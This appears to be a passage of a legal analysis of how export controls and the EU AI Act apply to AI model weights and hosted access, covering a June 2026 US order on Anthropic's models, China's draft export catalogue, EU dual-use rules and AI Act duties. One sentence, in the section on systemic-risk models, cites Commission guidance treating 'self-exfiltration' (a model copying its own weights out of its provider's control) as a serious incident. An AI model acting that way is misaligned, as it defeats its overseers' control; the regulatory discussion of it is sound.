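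A more basic objection to the 2014 opinion is that a foreign customer uses cloud software exactly as if it were on their own hard drive, as Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out. If a control is meant to keep an ability away from someone, where the program runs makes little difference. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the current rules, which depend on whether something has been sent or revealed.

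#### The argument from distillation

Commerce could argue that hosted access eventually reveals a model's technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government will make this argument, and notes that Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

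The argument is better than it may first appear, because a successful distiller really does get something valuable that it did not have before. But it has several weaknesses:

- The new model has its own weights. Distillation copies some of the original's behavior without disclosing any of the numbers in its weight file, so the argument works only if "technology" means the model's abilities and not its weights.
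- The EAR tolerate a similar risk with software. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet showing a foreign person object code is not a deemed export.
- A customer who asks for help with a few spreadsheets has not distilled anything. The argument might justify a limit on suspiciously large volumes of prompts, but not a license for every foreign customer.
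- The provider may not be the one responsible. In the 2016 rule, BIS explained that a hacker who takes technology from a database causes the release, not the unwitting victim. A company that knew a customer was distilling its model would be in a weaker position.

### Are the model's answers technology?

The third theory is Rozenshtein's suggestion that some of the answers a customer receives could be technology, such as those needed to develop software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, since the answer is on the customer's screen. It has its own premises, however:

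1. The answer is necessary for the development, production or use of an item subject to the EAR, or meets one of the other parts of the definition of technology.
2. The information is unpublished.
3. BIS requires a license to send that information to that customer.

Suppose a foreign customer asks a model how to build a tool for breaking into a bank's network, and the model gives a detailed, original answer. All three premises could be true, depending on how BIS classifies the tool. If the model writes the whole program, the answer might be software, and sending it abroad would then be an export in the ordinary sense.

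Most answers do not satisfy the first premise, because a translated letter or a summary of a court case, for example, is not necessary to make or use any controlled item. Others do not satisfy the second. If the flaws in the Fable demonstration had already been published, an answer that only described them would contain no controlled information.

It is also somewhat unclear who exports a model's answer. In 2009, BIS advised that a cloud company was generally not the exporter when a customer exported the results of the customer's own computations. Anthropic could cite this advice, but its model generates the answers and its servers send them, so it looks much more like an exporter than a company that only rents out computers does.

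The June 12 letter was not written for this theory: it did not identify particular answers or the items they might help someone develop, and it applied to answers that did not yet exist. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to say that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend on how good the safeguards were, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

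The theory therefore fits the government's stated concern about hacking better than the other two, but it supports a much narrower order. Anthropic would need a license only to give certain answers to certain customers, and it could comply by withholding those answers.

### Questions from Congress

The four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. They asked about the order's legal authority and whether other models had the same ability, including open-weight models that anyone could still use. They also asked whether Commerce had evaluated all of these models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

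In July, Under Secretary for Industry and Security Jeffrey Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way on is-informed letters. This explains the procedure for section 744.22(b) but leaves open the House members' question about section 4817, which has its own process.

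A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm it, but said that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit dissemination if they did not follow the process in a June 2026 executive order. Under that voluntary process, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. After the June letters, a developer that declines has to consider that BIS might send it a letter too.

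Developers may cooperate with the government without receiving a letter from it. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Five senators raised both cases in an August 3 letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which legal authorities the administration would use in future, and whether it would again use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. They also warned that customers may switch to Chinese models if they cannot predict whether American ones will stay available.

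### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS much clearer authority over remote access. It would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

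The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access by these elements:

- A foreign person gets access to an item subject to US jurisdiction.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

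The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they cannot buy, but the definition covers any item. BIS would no longer need to show that a prompt releases technology, but it would still have to show that the model or its weights are an item and that a customer who sends prompts has "access" to it. The definition would also cover a foreign person who connects from another city in the United States. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, told the House that it covered only people from countries such as China and Russia, but the printed text refers to any foreign person.

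The bill is evidence against the government's reading of current law, because much of it would be unnecessary if BIS could already regulate remote access. Its House sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The evidence is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency may already have, and one chamber's view in 2026 does not determine what a 2018 act means.

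Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. It covers access through cloud infrastructure, according to McCormick's office (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this version defines cloud services too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and there was no report of a Senate vote by early December 2026. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips places a condition on the chips' exporters, which BIS can do without the bill.

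### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and relied on Fable. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web reported that the company described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

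Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In its complaint, Legion disputes that cloud access is a release, which is the weakest point in Commerce's case.

The court may never decide the question, because Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and courts generally do not rule on an order that no longer affects anyone. Legion could reply that the dispute could easily return, since Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the license requirement. By early December 2026 there was no report of a ruling.

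### What each kind of control reaches

The object that a government controls largely determines who needs permission:

| Object of the control | Foreign engineer who loads the weights | Foreign customer who sends prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | May need a license | Free to use the model |
| The model, as in the June 12 letter | Needs a license | Needs a license, if access is an export |
| Dangerous answers | Needs a license only for those answers | Needs a license only for those answers |
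| Remote access, as in the House bill | Covered if connecting from another location | Covered if BIS requires a license and prompting counts as access |

In the running example, a control on weights lets the company sell access worldwide without asking where its customers come from, but a control on the model requires it to separate foreign from American customers. If it cannot do so, an order about foreign persons forces it to cut off Americans as well. To avoid this, a company would have to verify citizenship or permanent residency before giving anyone access to a model that BIS might restrict.

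Oddly, the June 12 approach also makes the rules as written stricter on a developer that keeps its weights private and monitors its customers than on one that gives the weights away, because section 744.22(b) generally does not reach published items. During the 2016 rulemaking, a commenter objected that a company could apparently free controlled technology from the rules by publishing it, but BIS kept the exemption. On this reading, Anthropic could have ended the license requirement by posting the weights for anyone to download. Commerce would no doubt have argued that the upload itself needed a license, and a company that tried this would be taking a serious legal risk.

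## Export lists in China, Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The US letters to Anthropic left open whether a foreign customer who uses a hosted model receives an export. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would settle the question for Chinese companies. Under the draft, a company exports a restricted model when it installs the model abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through a website, an app or an API. The question has mattered less in Europe, where the EU and UK control lists have had no entry for model weights. The EU and UK could still restrict a particular transfer under catch-all rules, which cover unlisted items.

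### What the Chinese draft controls

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it. According to the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), 23 of them concern AI: large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict that of the other 26, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported.

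The catalogue lists only technologies, so the draft treats a large model or a computer cluster as a source of technology. It covers a model's "core technologies" and the high-speed connections between chips or nodes in a cluster. The level of control for a model depends partly on its training data. The draft would prohibit exports for models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive grade, and restrict them for models trained on "important data", the grade below.

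Other large models would need a license if they met any one of three tests, which the journalist Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) sets out in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The number in the first test is the same as in 4E091, the former US entry for weights. If the company in the running example were Chinese, its model would narrowly meet the first test but have far too few parameters to meet the second. The third test is relative, so a model can stop meeting it when competitors release better ones. The government therefore doesn't have to raise a fixed number every year, but an exporter needs to know which ranking counts and on what date.

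The tests for agents are more detailed. An agent's planning technology would be restricted if it could break a task into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete at least 90 percent of the subtasks. These rates depend heavily on how hard the test tasks are. Other tests concern 60 or more agents working together, or an agent that can choose among 200 or more outside tools. High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work would fall under the prohibition instead.

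The draft would control weights in practice, although a weight file is less obviously a "core technology" of a model. The commerce ministry counts installing a restricted model abroad as an export, and nobody can install a model without its weights.

### Why installation counts as an export and access does not

The main test is whether restricted technology leaves China, according to a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's answers, which CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*. A company meets that test if it installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not if it only answers foreign customers' prompts through an API, an app, a website or software sold as an online service.

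The spokesperson also excluded lightweight installations on users' own devices. This is harder to reconcile with the test, because the weights are stored on a phone or laptop outside China. The ministry may regard such an installation as a product, since the spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies would not be controlled. The models that developers put on phones are also usually small, and few would meet the thresholds.

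The draft deliberately leaves overseas access to hosted models unrestricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. These companies would have lost foreign customers, but the restriction would also have addressed the risk of foreign users getting help with cyberattacks from a hosted model. The draft leaves that risk to the companies. The ministry gave the misuse of AI to create malicious code as one reason for the controls, but the draft deals with this by prohibiting exports of the technology for generating such code.

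The destination matters less under the draft than under 4E091, which favored 18 foreign countries and territories. The spokesperson said that the revision was not aimed at any country. The draft makes some exports easier, including those to a data center abroad that the Chinese company built and runs itself. The company could then use an automatic license, which the ministry says allows export almost as soon as the company files.

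### Open-source models under the draft

Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers, would be outside the controls. The ministry treats the open-source release of restricted technology separately, and the developer would get an automatic license for it. The first upload would therefore be a licensed export, and the controls would stop applying to the file only afterwards. In the US, by contrast, BIS has described publication as needing no license.

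The difference may be small while the license is automatic. However, a government that requires a filing before each release learns about the release in advance. It could also make the license harder to get later without creating a new power over publication, which BIS would have to do first.

The exemption appears to cover models whose developers publish only the weights. People's Daily (人民日报), in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), explains that Chinese writers mostly use "open source" to mean open weights when they describe models. A stricter reading that also required the training code and data would exclude most models that China calls open source. The announcement does not specify whether a license that limits redistribution would keep a model out of the public domain.

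The draft names no models, as Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Rong applied the tests to four of them:

| Model | Test it meets | Weights | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published | Published version outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Open-source version | Open-source version outside the controls |
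| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten in capability | Published | Published version outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Private | Restricted |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it falls within the tests only because of its ranking. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is the only model in the table that its developer would need a license to install abroad. The controls would therefore apply mainly to closed models and unpublished versions of open ones.

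### The registration duty and the missing final list

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, 2026. By early December there was no report of a final catalogue, so the license requirements were not yet in force. Since October 16, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. This duty also covers exports they had begun but not finished. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

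A company must register when:

1. it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent;
2. it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
3. a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller; or
4. the ministry tells it to register.

The form covers the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The announcement does not require approval before export. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Moonshot AI also published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

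The first three triggers are changes in legal rights, and none requires a file to cross a border. The third would cover the sale of a whole company, in which a foreign buyer can gain control of the weights while they stay on the same servers. Rong connects the revision to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal.

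A Chinese company that copies its weights to its own server abroad, without licensing them to anyone, does not clearly fall under any of the first three triggers. If a foreign subsidiary runs the server, the parent company has probably licensed the technology to it and should register.

### The Wassenaar definitions and the EU list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists by consensus. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and almost every EU country, but not China. Its lists bind companies only once a member writes them into its own law. The EU does this in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which covers dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses).

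Wassenaar and the EU define software almost exactly as the US EAR do, so the objection that weights contain no instructions applies in Europe as well. Wassenaar defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of "a product", while the EU definition uses "goods". The EU wording probably still covers information about computer programs, even though a literal reading would exclude it, because the EU list has entries for technology used to develop software.

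The General Technology Note makes the classification matter less than it does in the United States. Under this note, technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item. Showing that weights are necessary for the complete model therefore does not by itself make them controlled in the EU, because the complete model is not listed either.

The **General Software Note** removes three kinds of software from the list's software entries:

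- software that shops sell to the public without restriction, and that users can install without much help from the supplier (some encryption and other information-security software does not qualify);
- software in the public domain;
- the minimum object code needed to install, run, maintain or repair an item whose export the authorities have already approved.

Technology also has a public-domain exemption, but no equivalent of the exemption for software sold in shops. A company selling a small model in shops would therefore prefer its weights to be classified as software.

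The EU and Wassenaar test for being "in the public domain" resembles the US test for published items, which allows no restrictions on further dissemination, but the EU and Wassenaar disregard copyright restrictions. This helps a developer whose license forbids redistribution, though not conclusively, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, which no person wrote, and a ban that users accept by contract is not obviously a copyright restriction.

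#### Entries that come close

The version of Annex I that took effect on November 15, 2025 added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced chips, but did not add an entry for model weights. The European Commission usually updates the list each year, so exporters need to check for later versions.

The word "weights" appears in a note to entry 4A004, which covers "neural computers". The note describes hardware that can adjust the weights of the connections between its components, so a file of trained weights would not meet the description.

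Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how programs run. A general-purpose model that can write such code is not specially designed for it. A version fine-tuned only to produce attacks would more likely be covered, provided its weights and code together count as software.

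### What the catch-all clauses could reach

An unlisted item can still need an export authorization under the EU regulation. Three articles matter most for weights.

Article 4 applies when a national authority informs an exporter that an item may be intended for certain uses, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require an authorization. The procedure resembles a US is-informed letter, but the grounds are narrower. "Military end use" mainly means building the item into military equipment, or using it to develop or produce such equipment. Weights that an army installs in a drone would qualify, but weights it uses to translate documents probably would not.

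It is also unclear whether China counts as embargoed for this purpose. EU leaders announced the arms embargo on China in a 1989 political declaration, but the regulation refers to embargoes that the Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council has formally adopted.

Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The item must be specially designed for covert surveillance, so the article could cover a model built to analyze intercepted messages but is unlikely to cover a general chatbot.

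Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member country control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands has used this power for chipmaking equipment. A country could also use it to write its own entry for weights without waiting for Wassenaar, where a single member can block a change.

The UK kept the EU's system after leaving the EU but has since amended it. In April 2024 it added national entries for quantum computers and some semiconductor technology, but none for model weights. Its rule on military end use has been wider than the EU's since 2022. The government can, by notice, require a license for unlisted items intended for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed destination, including China. It could therefore require one for weights that the Chinese army wanted for translation.

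### Three cases in China and the EU

Suppose the company in the running example were based in China, with the draft in force, or in France, under the November 2025 version of Annex I. In both cases, the company starts with unpublished weights.

| Act | Company in China | Company in France |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Posts the weights online | Automatic license for the release | No authorization for listed items |
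| (b) Copies them to a data center abroad | License, automatic if the company runs the data center itself | None, unless a catch-all or national rule applies |
| (d) Sells access over the internet | Not an export of the model | None, unless a catch-all or national rule applies and access counts as an export |

In case (a), the French company has two defenses: weights are not on the list, and posting them would put them in the public domain. The second defense is weaker against the catch-all in Article 4, because the General Software Note exempts public software only from the list's own software entries, and Article 4 concerns items that are not on the list. The General Technology Note is worded more broadly, so the company might be better protected if its weights counted as technology rather than software. An authority would still have difficulty applying Article 4 to a public upload, because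 the article depends on an intended use and the upload has no particular recipient.

In case (b), whether there is an export depends on the destination. Under the EU regulation, an export means sending something out of the EU's customs territory, so sending a copy from Paris to Frankfurt is not an export, but sending one to Brazil is. The Chinese draft has no such zone.

Case (d) is less settled in the EU than in China. The EU definition of an export includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A customer who can only send prompts cannot obtain the weights, which suggests that the company has not made them available. But a government could argue that letting people use software makes it available, and the definition does not mention downloading. The EU also regulates technical assistance, including instruction or advice given electronically.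 Under Article 8, a provider needs authorization for assistance related to listed items if an authority has informed it of a weapons or military use covered by Article 4. A government worried about a model's answers could try to apply this rule without claiming that the company had exported the model.

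## The EU AI Act: a model is not a system

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers AI that companies supply inside the EU, whereas EU export law covers what leaves it. Article 2 applies the Act to these companies wherever they are established, according to the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's purpose is to promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

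The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models and has no separate category for weights, so whether weights are software or technology does not matter under the Act. A company needs to know whether it has supplied a model on the EU market, how much computation went into training it, and the terms on which the company released it.

### The definitions of a system and a model

Article 3(1), as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce an output, which may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content.

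Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many systems or applications. The Act does not separately define "model".

According to Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but do not create duties.

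Under the EU AI Act, Mistral AI's folder of weights, configuration file and tokenizer is at most a model. If a company adds a program to run the weights and a chat window, the result is an AI system.

The boundary is less clear than this example suggests. A model running on a server already takes inputs and infers outputs, which is most of what Article 3(1) describes. Only the recital places it outside the definition. A basic interface can be a few lines of code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, advises that an AI agent is typically a system because it usually has some form of interface, but finds it hard to be more precise because the law does not define agents.

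### Where weights appear in the Act

The Act mentions weights in an exemption for open-source models. To qualify, a company must publish the model's "parameters, including the weights", along with information on its architecture and use. The Act therefore treats weights as something to disclose and attaches its duties to the model.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large initial training run. Anything the same company develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. The company's checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed versions therefore count as one model, with one set of documents to keep up to date, even though their weights differ.

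The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the definitions of a system and a general-purpose model, the main duties for model providers, or the open-source exemptions. It also did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

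The changes most relevant to weights are these:

- The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 if the system is part of certain regulated products.
- From December 2, 2026, the Act bans some AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

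The Commission's July 2025 guidelines remain the main guidance on general-purpose models. Its later guidelines cover high-risk systems and transparency duties for certain systems, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

### The duties of a model provider

A provider is a person or organization that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. When a developer uploads a model to a website such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer rather than the website.

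The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. The company in the running example would pass 10²³ operations after training on about 42 billion tokens, a thousandth of its training data.

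This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do only one kind of task. In exceptional cases, a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations could qualify if it were capable enough.

Providers of general-purpose models have five main duties under Articles 53 and 54:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, for the AI Office and national authorities to request.
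2. Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is established outside it.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

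### Models with systemic risk

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights.

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

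The threshold is a tenth of the one in 4E091 and in the Chinese draft. A model with 400 billion weights passes it after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below it, so the presumption would not apply to that model, even though it slightly outscored Grok 4. The Commission would have to rely on the model's capabilities or designate it.

#### Counting and contesting

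The count covers the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even text the provider later discarded. If the provider merges sets of weights, it must add the computation used to produce each set. But if it distills the model from a larger one, it can leave out the computation used to train the larger model, which 4E091 counted in some cases. Distillation can therefore keep a capable model below the EU threshold.

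The European Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 percent. The company in the running example exceeds the EU threshold about tenfold, so an error of that size would not bring it below the threshold.

A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the operation count, but must supply the evidence. It could show that the model is no longer among the most advanced, since the standard rises as other models improve. It cannot rely on safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

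#### Duties that begin before the weights exist

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before the large training run starts, because companies plan their computing needs in advance. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model has any trained weights. An export rule about copying a file would make little sense at that stage, because there would be no trained weights to copy.

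Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. According to the Commission, serious incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the provider's control.

The cybersecurity duty is a poor fit for open-weight models with systemic risk, because nobody needs to steal weights that the provider has published. The provider must still assess and reduce risk, and the best time to do so is before releasing the weights.

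### Which acts place a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines give several examples:

- uploading the model to a public website for download
- offering access through an API or a cloud service
- copying the model onto a customer's own computers
- handing over a physical copy
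- building the model into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use

The Act treats downloads and API access the same way, although only a download gives the customer the weights. Supplying a model for use is enough for the Act to apply, so the EU does not need to show that a prompt transfers or reveals anything. Whether a prompt does so is the central question in the dispute over the June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models.

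A model used only internally still counts as on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes a narrow exception for a provider that puts its own model into its own system for purely internal use. The use must not be essential to serving others or affect people's rights, and the model must not pose systemic risk.

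The definition excludes a model not yet on the market while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping. According to *Recital 97*, the duties apply if the developer later releases it.

A developer outside the EU can clearly exclude the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Without the exclusion, the original developer would be the provider, even if it had supplied the model only outside the EU.

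### The open-source exemption in Article 53(2)

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to provide information to other companies. Article 54(6) exempts them from the duty to appoint an EU representative. The reason, given in recital 102, is that a model is already highly transparent when its weights, architecture and usage information are public.

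#### License freedoms

The license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the exemption does not apply. The European Commission lists terms that disqualify a license:

- permission for research or noncommercial use only
- a ban on passing on the model or parts of it
- a separate license for companies with more than a certain number of users
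- a separate commercial license for particular uses

The license can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on comparable terms. The developer can verify users' identities for security, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The guidelines are less consistent about safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission allows only limits on use that ensure attribution and distribution on comparable terms. In a later one, it also accepts specific, proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to develop weapons probably fits the later paragraph, but a ban on using it to build a competing product would not.

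#### Publication

The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, in a form that lets people run and change it. The usage information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building the model into a system.

The provider does not have to publish the training data or training code, so "open source" in the Act is closer to the stricter meaning of "open-weight" than to the release of the whole production workflow.

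#### Monetization

The provider also cannot charge for access, use, modification or distribution. The Commission interprets this broadly. In its view, a provider monetizes a model by offering it only on the provider's own website, in return for payment or with paid advertising, or by charging for support that users need to make the model work.

Requiring personal data in return for access has the same effect unless the provider uses the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it. The US test for published items is probably more lenient about forms that ask for contact details.

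A company can still earn money from an open model by selling optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as people can get and use the model freely without them. By the same reasoning, it could sell hosted access while offering the weights for free download. Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of company in EU law, do not count as monetization.

#### Duties that remain

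The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-content summary. Publishing the weights does not replace either duty, because a person who downloads them usually cannot tell which books or websites the developer used.

Developers of open models may not expect a further duty in Article 25(4). A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. The article exempts suppliers of open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models", and the amended text also names AI models among the things a company may supply. It is hard to see how a developer could make an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights. The duty will take effect at the same time as the other rules for high-risk systems, so the Commission has some time to explain it.

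The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, those that pose systemic risk. Their providers must meet all the duties in Articles 53, 54 and 55, even if they publish the weights under a permissive license.

### Article 2(12) and open-source systems

Article 2(12) separately exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the banned practices in Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50.

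| | Article 2(12) | Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | AI system | General-purpose AI model |
| Effect | The Act does not apply to the system | The documentation and information duties do not apply |
| Publication of weights | Not mentioned | Required |
| Lost if | The system is high-risk or falls under Article 5 or 50 | The model poses systemic risk |

Article 2(12) does not exempt a model from the rules for models. According to Recital 97, those rules continue to apply when a model forms part of a system.

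The difference matters for the new ban on systems that generate intimate images. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An open-source image generator with a user interface can fall under it, since Article 5 overrides Article 2(12). Weights posted by themselves are not a system, so the Act's wording does not seem to ban uploading them. The ban could still apply to the first person who adds an interface and offers the result to others.

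In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council recognized that what a provider can do after release depends on how it distributed the system. A provider should use reasonable measures to correct known misuse, taking into account whether the release was open source.

### Testing three releases

#### A model with a restricted license

Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ operations. The model is general-purpose but far below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed. The company lets anyone download the weights on the same terms as Meta's Llama 3.1 license.

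Meta's model does not qualify for the exemption. Its rule that companies with very many users must get a separate license almost exactly matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. Asking all users for contact information would probably disqualify the model too, unless Meta used the information only for security.

The release is still lawful, but the company must meet all five duties, or the first four if it is established in the EU. If it removed both terms and published the architecture and usage information, it would need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

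#### A fine-tuned model

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission suggests applying this rule when the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. This test resembles the 25 percent limit in 4E091's rule on derived models.

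If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the original has 400 billion weights and took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is about 2.7 × 10²⁵. The results are:

| Additional training | Operations added | New provider if the original figure is known? | New provider if it is unknown? |
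|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.24 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.96 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 13 trillion tokens | 3.12 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

A company that cannot find out how the original developer trained the model is therefore in a worse position. Open weights help only partly, because the company can learn the number of parameters from the files but not the number of training tokens.

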